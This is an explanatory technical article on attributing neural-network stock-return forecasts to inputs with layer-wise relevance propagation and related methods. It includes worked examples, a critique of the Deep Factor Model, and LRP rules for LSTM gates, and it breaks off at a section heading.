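# Explaining Neural-Network Stock Return Forecasts with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, DeepLIFT and Shapley Values

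## How neural networks forecast returns, and what an explanation of a forecast claims

Attribution methods divide the output of a fitted model among its inputs. In a neural network that forecasts stock returns, the inputs are measurements of a company, such as its recent share-price performance or the ratio of its net assets to its market value. The output is a forecast of the stock's return over the next period, usually a month. An input's attribution is the share of the forecast that the method assigns to it, which may be positive or negative.

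Three methods appear repeatedly in the finance literature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the forecast back through the network one layer at a time. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between the forecast and the forecast for a reference input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

### From company data to a portfolio

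Most of these forecasts are cross-sectional, meaning they compare many stocks at one date. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026) uses a typical design that largely follows a 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. The inputs are 153 company characteristics and 8 macroeconomic series. At the end of September 2023, for example, the network uses the latest figures public by that date to predict each stock's October return in excess of the Treasury bill rate. The panel covers US stocks from 1963 to 2023, with about 5,000 in a typical month. Each month, Peng and Wang replace every company characteristic with its rank among that month's stocks, so the network receives ranks rather than raw accounting figures.

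The first network learns from predictors through 1986 and forecasts the next twelve months. The researchers then add a year of data, refit, and repeat, so no forecast uses later returns. Each published forecast is the average of the forecasts from ten networks that differ only in their random starting point.

The manager of a long-short portfolio ranks stocks by forecast each month, then buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth. In the equal-weighted version, which Barendse and Cheng (2026) write as a formula in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, each of the N stocks gets a weight of 10/N if it is in the top tenth, −10/N if it is in the bottom tenth, and zero otherwise. With 5,000 stocks, that means 500 purchases and 500 short sales of 0.2% each. The portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts, so multiplying every forecast by 100 would leave it unchanged,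 as Peng and Wang point out when discussing how to measure accuracy. But it would also multiply every attribution by 100.

Practitioners usually discuss inputs in groups called factors, which are families of related characteristics thought to explain returns. They call each measured input within a factor a descriptor. The grouping below comes from *Deep Factor Model* (Nakagawa, Uchida and Aoshima, 2018), a study of Japanese stocks.

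| Factor | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Value | Sales, net income, net assets and operating cash flow, each divided by market value |
| Momentum | Return over the past month, over the past 12 months without the latest, and over the past 60 months |
| Size | Logarithm of market value; a measure of how far the price moves per unit of trading |
| Quality | Return on equity, return on assets, accruals, leverage |
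| Risk | Volatility and skewness over 60 months; beta, the stock's sensitivity to the market |

### Linear factor models, for return and for risk

The traditional tool is a linear factor model. For one stock in one period it reads

r = a + X₁F₁ + X₂F₂ + … + e

where r is the stock's return, a is a constant, each X is the stock's exposure to a factor, each F is that factor's return over the period, and e is an error specific to the stock. Nobody knows the coming month's factor returns, so a forecaster can put their historical averages in place of the F terms. If value has returned 0.4% a month per unit of exposure and a stock's exposure is 2, value adds 0.8 percentage points to its forecast, whatever the stock's momentum or size. The terms of the equation are already an explanation. Correlated factors can make the estimated coefficients unreliable, but there is no puzzle about how to divide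 the forecast once the coefficients are there.

The same equation is also used to model risk. Whereas a return model forecasts which stocks will rise, a risk model describes what a portfolio is exposed to. Its output is a covariance matrix, which shows how much each stock's return varies and how strongly the returns move together. Factors make this matrix easier to estimate, as Tzikas, Candès and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors*. The matrix for the 870 large US stocks in their study has 378,885 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a short history. The factor model builds it from the exposures, the covariance of a few factor returns and one residual variance per stock. In a fundamental model, the analyst uses an observable figure such as the price-to-earnings ratio as the exposure and estimates the factor's return by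 regressing stock returns on it. MSCI sells well-known models of this general kind under the Barra name.

If value stocks have earned no premium on average, a large value exposure can add nothing to a portfolio's forecast return, yet the portfolio can still lose heavily in a month when value stocks fall together. Nakagawa and colleagues propose using LRP attributions of a network's forecasts as the risk model, but an attribution contains no covariances. So if value accounts for 40% of a forecast, we cannot infer its share of the portfolio's variance.

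### What changes with a network

Nakagawa and colleagues give two reasons for moving from a linear model to a nonlinear one. In a linear model, each factor acts independently, so the model misses interactions, and the expected return can grow without limit as an exposure grows. An analyst can add an interaction by hand, but has to know which one to add.

More flexible models improve return forecasts in some markets, but the gain is doubtful in others. CFA Institute's *Machine Learning Improves Return Forecasting* (2026) describes a Canadian study by Najah Attig and Chahine Attig in which machine-learning portfolios had Sharpe ratios (average excess return divided by volatility) above 0.75, compared with about 0.30 for the linear benchmark. The advantage was strongest among small and illiquid stocks, while linear models with a penalty on large coefficients did well among large, liquid ones.

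A feed-forward network computes its forecast in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The calculation from inputs to output is called the forward pass.

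A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let V be a stock's value score and M its momentum score, both standardised so that 0 is the average stock and 1 is one standard deviation above it. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(V + M − 1)

h2 = ReLU(V − M)

forecast = h1 + 0.5·h2, in percent

The neuron h1 is positive only when the two scores add up to more than 1, and h2 only when the value score is above the momentum score. A stock with V = 2 and M = 1 is cheap and has been rising faster than average. For this stock, h1 = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the forecast is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5%.

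Three other stocks show how the coefficients have changed. The last column gives the slope of the forecast with respect to momentum, M, which is the change in the forecast per unit of M for a small rise in M.

| V | M | h1 | h2 | Forecast | Slope in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0% | +1.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0% | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |

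The weights are the same for all four stocks, but more momentum raises the forecast for the first two, lowers it for the third and leaves the fourth unchanged. A linear regression would have one coefficient for momentum. Here the weights on M are +1 and −1, and neither is the effect of momentum. With 161 inputs and several layers, no one can work out each input's effect by reading the weights, so dividing the forecast among the inputs requires an additional rule.

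Most such rules aim for completeness, which means the attributions must add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and a reference output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) calls this property crucial for financial auditing, where someone must account for every basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). The total differs between methods. LRP, where the property is called conservation, aims to divide the whole forecast. The Shapley version applied to return forecasts in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the stock's forecast and the average forecast in the training data. If a stock's forecast is 1.5% and the average is 0.6%, LRP has 1.5 percentage points to distribute and the Shapley method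 has 0.9.

Completeness is also a weak requirement. For a forecast of 1% from two inputs, attributions of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all satisfy it. It ensures that no part of the forecast is left unexplained, but it doesn't determine the right way to divide the forecast between the inputs, which is where the methods differ.

### How little there is to explain

The usual accuracy measure is the out-of-sample R², calculated on months outside the training data. Peng and Wang define it as one minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared returns, so a model that always forecasts zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Their networks averaged between 0.09% and 0.33%, depending on the architecture and the number of layers. These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Peng and Wang drop the most extreme 5% of forecasts each month and rescale the rest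 by a factor fitted to the test data, which prevents the score from falling below zero.

An R² of 0.33% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and return. For a stock whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, the part the model can forecast has a standard deviation of roughly 0.6%. This is still enough to make money on paper, because the errors partly cancel across hundreds of positions. The networks that averaged an R² of 0.33% produced long-short portfolios with an average annual Sharpe ratio of 2.07 before trading costs.

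Other financial series are easier to forecast than returns. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) benchmarks about a dozen methods that forecast each series from its own past alone. On asset returns, no family of methods beat the historical average, and deep learning had a median R² of −2.9%. Its median R² was 62% on basis spreads, which are price gaps that tend to widen when funding is scarce. Company characteristics evidently add some information that a stock's own history lacks, but not much. *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) finds in simulations that networks with a penalty on large weights are good at capturing nonlinear functions of weak signals, which gives some reason to expect a network to find the weak signal in returns.

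Because the R² is low, explaining a forecast usually explains little of the stock's actual return. Suppose the stock with the 2.5% forecast falls by 6%. A complete attribution accounts for all of the 2.5% but none of the 8.5-point gap between forecast and result, so it cannot tell a client why the stock fell.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, split the expected squared forecast error into irreducible noise and estimation error, the distance between the fitted model and the true predictable part of the return. Either can cause a low R². For the US market as a whole, they calculate that true predictability is at least 20%, while the best monthly models reach 1% to 2%. Those figures are for the market index and shouldn't be assumed to hold for single stocks, but the same split applies to both. Barendse and Cheng show that estimation error can still matter in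 panels with thousands of stocks, because the stocks share common inputs and tend to move together, so adding more of them supplies less new information than their number suggests.

An attribution divides the fitted forecast, including its estimation error, among the inputs. The statement "momentum adds 0.5 points" can therefore be exactly right about the network and still partly reflect noise that the network fitted in training.

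### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a fund manager reports that momentum was the most important input last year. This could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The narrowest reading is that the model used momentum. This is a claim about the fitted function, so its truth doesn't depend on what the market does. One can test it by changing the momentum inputs and recalculating the forecasts. It applies only to that model. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach fitted more than a thousand return models, varying the algorithm, target, inputs and training scheme. According to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, the variation in portfolio returns from these choices exceeded the ordinary standard error by 59%. What one network used is therefore weak evidence about which patterns machine-learning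 models in general use to forecast stock returns.

A model can rely heavily on an input that makes its forecasts worse, so a large attribution to momentum does not show that momentum made the forecasts accurate. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) measure each predictor's contribution to accuracy separately. They divide the out-of-sample loss among the predictors, where conventional methods divide the forecast, and then compare the two rankings. A large gap between the rankings means that the inputs the model relied on in training were not the ones that reduced its loss out of sample. They apply the method to US inflation, but it works for any forecast and any loss function. Unlike an attribution of a forecast, it requires realised outcomes.

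Chang and Lyu (2026), in *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, compared several kinds of network on daily returns, using four portfolios of 50 mid-sized US companies over three years. The second most accurate model lost money after trading costs. Accuracy is averaged over all the stocks, while profit depends on the few at the top and bottom of the ranking and on how often they change. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore divide portfolio performance directly among groups of predictors. In their US data, the groups they label Risk and Momentum mostly raised the portfolio's performance until 2002 and often lowered it afterwards. Their method gives zero to any input the model does not use, so the negative figures mean that the model was still using these inputs when they lowered performance. An attribution of the forecasts alone could have shown momentum as important in both periods.

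The most ambitious reading of an attribution to momentum is that momentum moves prices. García-García and colleagues warn that standard attributions describe correlations the model uses, which may not be causal. In their example, a model predicts more crime where there are more police because cities send police to places with crime, so cutting the police on the basis of that model would be a disaster. The same problem arises with value. A network may forecast high returns for stocks that are cheap relative to their net assets because such companies are often close to distress and investors demand a higher return for holding them. The attribution would go to value, the input the network received, and would look the same if investors had underpriced those companies by mistake.

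## Dividing a forecast with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the forecast at the output and divides it backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Each neuron's share is split among the neurons in the layer below. The share that a neuron or an input receives is its relevance, measured in the same unit as the forecast, here percentage points of monthly return.

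*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, where it highlights the pixels that led to a label such as "cat". The paper defines LRP by a set of constraints, chiefly that conservation holds in every layer, but some formulas that satisfy them are useless. One of the paper's counterexamples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the output, but they all have its sign, so an input that lowered a positive forecast appears to have raised it.

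### The basic rule

In the forward pass, neuron j sends the product aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k, where aⱼ is the activation of j and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection. These contributions and the bias bₖ add up to zₖ, the number that goes into the activation function of k. The backward pass reuses the same products. If k has relevance Rₖ, then j receives from it

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

and the relevance of j is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

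For the earlier stock with V = 2 and M = 1, h1 = ReLU(V + M − 1) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(V − M) = 1, so the forecast is h1 + 0.5·h2 = 2.5%.

1. The output received 2 from h1 and 0.5 from h2, and it has no bias. So h1 gets a relevance of 2 and h2 gets 0.5.
2. The sum in h1 was 2 from value, 1 from momentum and −1 from the bias, which makes 2. Its relevance is also 2, so value gets 2, momentum 1 and the bias −1.
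3. The sum in h2 was 2 from value and −1 from momentum, which makes 1. Its relevance is only 0.5, so value gets 1 and momentum −0.5.
4. Adding up the two routes gives value 3.0, momentum 0.5 and the bias −1.0.

Momentum's 0.5 is the net result of +1.0 through h1 and −0.5 through h2.

### What to do with the bias

The three relevances add up to the forecast of 2.5%, but the two inputs alone add up to 3.5%. Bach and colleagues give the general formula. Together, the inputs to neuron k receive

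Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

For h1 this is 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3, or one and a half times the neuron's own relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to a type of recurrent network, treats the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1. Relevance that reaches this neuron stays there because it has no inputs.

An analyst who wants the inputs to account for the whole forecast can leave the bias out of the denominator, which makes conservation exact, as Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. The 2 points in h1 then split in the ratio 2 to 1, and the totals become 2.33 for value and 0.17 for momentum. Alternatively, as Bach and colleagues mention, the analyst can keep the bias in the denominator and then spread its relevance over the neuron's inputs. An equal split takes half a point from each and leaves value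 with 2.5 and momentum with zero. Momentum therefore adds half a point, a sixth of a point or zero to the same forecast, depending only on how the analyst treats the bias.

Leaving the bias out can also make the denominator of an active ReLU neuron negative or close to zero. With the bias counted, the denominator equals the neuron's activation, so it is always positive. Suppose a data supplier measures momentum from a point three standard deviations below the average stock, so that scores are rarely negative. The stock's momentum score is now 4, and the modeller changes the biases to keep every forecast the same, giving h1 = ReLU(V + M − 4) and h2 = ReLU(V − M + 3). With the bias left out, value now gets 0.17 and momentum 2.33, exactly the reverse of the earlier result. The contributions to h2 are now 2 and −4, which add up to −2 although the neuron is active. Because this sum is negative,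 value receives negative relevance from h2 even though it raises the neuron's activation.

Counting the bias only partly solves the problem. Value keeps its 3.0, but momentum rises from 0.5 to 2.0, and the bias falls from −1.0 to −2.5 to offset this. This happens because LRP measures each input from zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls this reference implicit, since the user never chooses it. If the analyst standardises the inputs, zero represents the average stock, so a stock with average momentum gets no relevance for momentum. If the inputs are ranks scaled from 0 to 1, zero represents the lowest-ranked stock.

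### Slope times input

A simpler method, gradient × input, also gives the first result, 3.0 and 0.5, without any backward division. It multiplies each input by the slope of the forecast in that input. At V = 2 and M = 1, the slope is 1.5 in value and 0.5 in momentum, which gives 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The agreement is no coincidence. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient × input when the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the calculation includes the biases. The argument is short. The activation of an active ReLU neuron is zₖ itself. If its relevance is that activation times sₖ, the slope of the forecast with respect to it, then zₖ cancels:

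(aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖsₖ = aⱼ · wⱼₖsₖ

By the chain rule, summing the right-hand side over all the neurons that j feeds gives aⱼ times the slope of the forecast with respect to aⱼ. An inactive neuron has zero relevance and passes no slope back to earlier layers. At the output, the relevance is the forecast and the slope is 1, so relevance equals activation times slope there, and the same is true in each layer down to the inputs.

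The equality holds only if every layer uses the basic rule, with the bias in every denominator and no stabilising term. It fails for smooth activation functions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, for these functions, LRP replaces the slope with the ratio of the function's output to its input. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so LRP passes back about seven times as much through that neuron as the slope would.

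For a ReLU network, then, the basic rule extends the local slope in a straight line to zero, although the forecast's actual slope may change along the way. Value has a relevance of 3.0, but setting V to zero lowers the forecast by only 2.5 points, from 2.5% to zero, because the slope drops from 1.5 to 1.0 once V falls below M. The rule's equality with gradient × input is also useful in practice. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that gradient × input involves no fraction, so no denominator can come too close to zero.

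### Forecasts close to zero

Monthly return forecasts are often close to zero, and such a forecast can be the sum of large contributions in opposite directions. Suppose a single hidden neuron receives +2.00 from value and −1.95 from momentum and passes the sum to the output with a weight of 1, giving a forecast of 0.05%. Value then has a relevance of 2.00, or 4,000% of the forecast, and momentum has a relevance of −1.95, or −3,900%.

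If momentum's contribution falls from −1.95 to −1.99, the forecast falls to 0.01%. The relevances hardly change, but value's share of the forecast jumps to 20,000%. At −2.01 the neuron switches off and both relevances drop to zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute relevances gives more stable shares, 51% and 49% when momentum contributes −1.95, but hides that the two inputs nearly cancelled. Letzgus and colleagues recommend keeping the unit of the prediction in the explanation, which for return forecasts means reporting signed percentage points. "Value +2.00, momentum −1.95" is far more informative to a risk manager than either set of percentages.

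Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes even the relevances in percentage points useless. If the same neuron has a bias of +1.00, it forecasts an ordinary 1.05%. With the bias in the denominator, the relevances are 2.00 points for value, −1.95 for momentum and 1.00 for the bias. Without it, the rule multiplies 1.05 by 2.00/0.05 and by −1.95/0.05, which gives +42.0 points for value and −41.0 for momentum.

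### The epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules

Bach and colleagues knew that the basic rule could produce unbounded values when zₖ is small. Their epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator when zₖ is positive and subtracts it when zₖ is negative. With ε = 0.1, the near-zero example changes from 2.00 and −1.95 to 0.67 and −0.65. These add up to 0.017, so ε absorbs two thirds of the forecast. It has much less effect where the sums are large. For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, using the same ε in both layers absorbs 0.23 percentage points.

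The epsilon rule suits regression because it treats positive and negative contributions alike. But ε has the same unit as zₖ, and monthly returns are small numbers. If the network outputs a 2.5% return as 0.025 instead of 2.5, an ε of 0.1 absorbs 80% of the forecast in the first backward step. An ε that works for standardised outputs can therefore leave little of the forecast explained when returns are in decimals.

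The gamma rule favours positive contributions by multiplying each of them by 1 + γ and leaving the negative ones unchanged. It then divides as before. According to Letzgus and colleagues, the basic rule usually gives noisy explanations in deep ReLU networks, while a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust ones that tend to be closer to Shapley values.

Letzgus and colleagues' version of the rule boosts positive weights, whereas the version in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) boosts positive products of weight and activation. The two are the same after a ReLU layer, where activations are never negative. The difference matters at the input layer, because standardised descriptors are negative for about half of all stocks. For the stock with V = 1 and M = −1, value and momentum each contribute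 +1 to h2. With γ = 1, boosting products gives them equal relevance, but boosting weights gives value two thirds of the relevance.

As γ grows without limit, the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. Bach and colleagues obtain this rule as a special case of one that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Binder and colleagues show that under the positive-only rule each input's share of the output lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights. In the near-zero example, the rule assigns 0.05 to value and nothing to momentum, so the scores don't show that momentum's negative contribution reduced the forecast almost to zero.

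The table applies each rule to the stock with the 2.5% forecast.

| Rule | Value | Momentum | Bias | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias counted | 3.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | |
| Basic, bias spread equally | 2.50 | 0.00 | | |
| Basic, bias left out | 2.33 | 0.17 | | |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 2.71 | 0.48 | −0.92 | 0.23 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.27 | 0.63 | −0.40 | |
| Positive-only | 1.83 | 0.67 | | |

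Higgs and colleagues measured how far the rules diverge in a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables, by comparing explanations at 500 points. The epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. The positive-only rule had a correlation of only 0.68, although the team applied it in just one layer. They accept this rule for outputs that cannot be negative, citing a network that estimates radar reflectivity, but warn that in other regressions it loses the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence.

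Return forecasts are often negative, and the positive-only and gamma rules can then assign relevance with the wrong sign, which is worse than losing information. Suppose one hidden neuron contributes +1 to the output and another contributes −2, for a forecast of −1%. The positive-only rule assigns the whole −1 to the first neuron, which pushed the forecast up. The gamma rule with γ = 1 has a denominator of zero, and with γ = 2 it assigns −3 to the first neuron and +2 to the second, so both signs are wrong. These errors can occur only at the output, because an active hidden neuron always has a positive sum. An analyst who wants the smoother results of the gamma rule can use it in the hidden layers and keep the basic rule at the output.

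Different software packages can give different relevances under the same rule. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports a test on a model with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so the output is 0.75. Under the positive-only rule, the innsight package gave the input a relevance of 0.75, while the innvestigate package gave it 1, probably because innvestigate counts the bias among the positive contributions even when it is negative.

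For a return forecast, the basic rule with the bias on its own line seems the easiest to defend. It keeps the signs of the contributions, and anyone with the network can check it by computing slopes. Its weakness is that the amount on the bias line, which is left unexplained, can be large.

### The Deep Factor Model

Nakagawa and colleagues applied LRP to stock selection in the Deep Factor Model. They forecast next month's return for the stocks in TOPIX, an index of the Tokyo Stock Exchange that had 1,948 members in March 2016. Their text mentions 17 descriptors, but their table lists 16, grouped into five factors. They enter each of the 16 at five dates, three months apart, which makes 80 inputs. To forecast the return for March 2016, for example, the network uses figures from February 2016 and from November, August, May and February 2015.

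They trained two ReLU networks. The shallow one has three hidden layers of 80, 50 and 10 neurons, and the deep one has six, with two layers of each size. Each month they refitted both networks on the latest 60 months of data and forecast the next month's returns, for 120 months from April 2006 to March 2016. The comparison models were a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and support vector regression, all with the default settings of a standard software library. For each model, they built an equally weighted portfolio by buying the 20% of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

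| | Shallow network | Deep network | Linear regression | Random forest | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, points | 6.63 | 6.69 | 6.79 | 7.28 | 17.13 |
| Root mean squared error, points | 9.51 | 9.53 | 9.65 | 10.24 | 19.62 |
| Annual return | 10.81% | 10.31% | 8.17% | 0.12% | 1.46% |
| Annual volatility | 7.65% | 6.86% | 8.20% | 5.43% | 9.66% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

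The shallow network's root mean squared error is only 1.5% below that of the linear regression. The Sharpe ratios differ more, but an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from ten years of monthly returns has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the gap of 0.09 between the two networks is weak evidence of a real difference. The lead of about 0.5 over the linear model is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how correlated the portfolios' returns were, which Nakagawa and colleagues do not report. They also do not mention trading costs, which matter for a portfolio that is re-sorted every month.

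They conclude that the relationship between factors and returns is nonlinear. That may be true, but their linear regression had no penalty on large coefficients and used 80 inputs, which included five closely related readings of every descriptor. A penalised linear model would have been a fairer comparison. Support vector regression was also at a disadvantage, because the library by default ignores training errors smaller than 0.1, which is ten percentage points if returns are in decimals.

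### From 80 relevances to five factor shares

To explain a stock's forecast, Nakagawa and colleagues use LRP to assign each input a relevance, then add up the relevances within each factor. The value factor has four descriptors at five dates, so its total covers 20 inputs. To explain a portfolio, they average each input's relevance over the stocks before grouping the inputs by factor. Averaging preserves completeness, so if each stock's relevances add up to its forecast, the averaged relevances add up to the portfolio's average forecast.

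Average relevances can also hide what the portfolio holds. In the two-neuron network, take three stocks with scores (V, M) of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1). Their momentum relevances are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, an average of 1.0. The third stock is a recent loser, but its momentum relevance is positive because it is the product of a negative score and a negative slope. A client who sees only the average might infer that the portfolio buys recent winners.

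Nakagawa and colleagues apply the procedure to the deep network's February 2016 forecasts for the stock with the highest forecast and for the top fifth of stocks. In both cases, quality and value together account for more than half of the total relevance, while size accounts for little. They link the result for value to earlier evidence that value works better than momentum in Japan, and the result for quality to Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which encouraged companies to set targets for return on equity. They infer from size's small share that profitable opportunities exist among both large and small companies.

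This reading calls for caution because quality and value supply 8 of the 16 descriptors, so they would account for half of the relevance if it were spread equally across the inputs. Size supplies 2 and would account for an eighth. A share of "more than half" is therefore a weak finding unless it is well above half. The link to the governance code is also weak, because the code took effect in June 2015 and at most nine of the 60 training months came after that.

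The percentages depend on calculations that the study doesn't fully describe. Nakagawa and colleagues print an LRP formula with no bias term, although their networks have biases, so the denominators may have been close to zero or negative. They don't explain how they turned negative relevances into percentages, or say whether they standardised the inputs. One size descriptor is the logarithm of market value. Without standardisation, it would be far from zero for every company, and its relevance would depend on whether market value was measured in yen or millions of yen.

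The explanation also covers only one date out of 120, and only the stocks the portfolio would buy. It divides their whole forecast and doesn't isolate what made their forecasts higher than those of other stocks. Letzgus and colleagues show why LRP cannot easily isolate this. Subtracting a reference value from the output, such as the market's average forecast of 0.6%, changes only the output bias. For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, the relevance of value would stay at 3.0 and that of momentum at 0.5, while the bias would fall from −1.0 to −1.6.

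Nakagawa and colleagues check the result only by comparing it with correlations. For the stocks in the top fifth, they correlate each descriptor with the forecast and average the coefficients within each factor. The Spearman rank correlations are 0.24 for momentum, 0.22 for quality, 0.14 for both risk and size, and 0.08 for value. Value has a large relevance but a small correlation, and size shows the opposite pattern, so they conclude that an analyst without LRP could misinterpret the factors.

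The disagreement does not show that LRP is right, because relevance and correlation measure different things. If value adds 1.0 point to the forecast for every stock in the top fifth while momentum adds between 0.1 and 0.3, value supplies most of each forecast but explains none of the differences between them. A large relevance and a correlation near zero would then both be correct. The averaging can also lower a factor's correlation, since descriptors with opposite signs cancel. Size has a correlation of 0.14, the same as risk and lower than momentum or quality, so the correlations hardly single it out. A more direct test would have been to remove or alter the value inputs and see whether the forecasts changed as the relevances implied, but Nakagawa and colleagues did not do this.

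Later literature has credited this line of work with more than the Deep Factor Model paper reports. García-García and colleagues write that "Nakagawa et al. (2019)" found exposures that varied with market conditions, with value sometimes dominating in recoveries and becoming irrelevant or negative in liquidity crises. They also mention Spearman and Kendall correlations, which fits the Deep Factor Model, but LRP results for a single month cannot show a change between regimes. Their reference list has no entry for the work, so they may have had another study in mind. *Deep Learning for Multi-factor Models in Regional and Global Stock Markets* (Abe and Nakagawa, 2020) extends the approach beyond Japan and again finds that it produces higher risk-adjusted returns than other machine-learning models.

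## Applying relevance propagation to recurrent and attention-based forecasters

The Deep Factor Model takes in descriptors from five dates side by side, so its structure does not encode their order. A recurrent network processes the dates in order and carries a memory from one to the next. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The LRP rules described so far divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, but an LSTM also multiplies signals together, so LRP needs an extra rule for those products.

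### Dividing a product

At each date t, an LSTM updates a memory cell c and computes an output h:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The candidate g carries new information and lies between −1 and 1. The three gates lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the output. The network computes the candidate and the gates from the current descriptors and its previous output.

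LRP can divide relevance among the terms of the sum in the first line as usual, but a product has no separate terms to divide it among. If a gate of 0.25 multiplies a signal of 0.8, the result is 0.2, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole 0.2.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already affected the product's size in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product later receives. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* justifies this mathematically by approximating the product's relevance with a first-order expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A gate never quite reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, and the gate's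 term vanishes. The result is exact if the signal has a ReLU activation or none, and approximate with tanh.

Suppose momentum alone sets the signal, volatility alone sets the gate, and the forecast, in percent, is five times the product of the signal and the gate. With a signal of 0.8 and a gate of 0.25, the forecast is 1.0%. Momentum gets a relevance of 1.0 and volatility gets zero. A month later, momentum is the same, but volatility has fallen and the gate has opened to 0.75, so the forecast is 3.0%. Momentum's relevance has tripled to 3.0 and volatility's is still zero, although the fall in volatility caused the entire rise in the forecast. A client who compared the two monthly reports would think momentum had become stronger.

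In a real LSTM, every descriptor feeds both the candidate and the gates, so the rule would assign volatility some relevance through the candidate but still miss its influence through the gates. This could matter a lot in finance, since a network that learns to suppress the momentum signal in turbulent markets may well do so by closing a gate.

### Other rules for gates

One alternative splits the relevance equally, so in the first month momentum and volatility would get 0.5 each. Another divides it in proportion to the gate and signal values, so the gate gets 0.25/(0.25 + 0.8), or 24%. The proportional rule fails when the signal is negative and about as large as the gate. With a signal of −0.3 and a gate of 0.25, the forecast is −0.375%, but the gate gets a relevance of +1.88 and the signal −2.25. Using absolute values in the proportions avoids this.

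Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested all four rules on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 small LSTMs to pick two numbers out of a sequence and subtract the second from the first. Under the signal-takes-all rule, the relevances had correlations of 0.99 with the first number and −0.99 with the second. Under the equal split, the correlations were 0.08 and −0.29, and the two proportional rules did no better overall. Gradient × input did about as well as the signal-takes-all rule, but it did worse in a second test, in which they removed the most relevant words from film reviews and measured the loss of accuracy.

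The subtraction task has no separate inputs that mark which numbers to use, because Arras and colleagues thought it unclear what relevance a marker should receive. Volatility in the example above is such a marker, since it determines how much another input counts. The test therefore supports the rule for inputs that carry information, but does not show how to treat inputs that control the gates.

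Another option is to change the network. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes an LSTM whose inputs feed only the candidate and whose gates depend only on previous outputs. The current descriptors therefore cannot affect the current gates, though past descriptors still can through those outputs. The design also fixes the forget gate at 1 so that older dates do not fade. With a forget gate of 0.5, the oldest of five dates would keep only 6% of its contribution to the memory. Before using this design for return forecasts, one would need to check that it predicts as well as a standard LSTM.

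### The Deep Recurrent Factor Model

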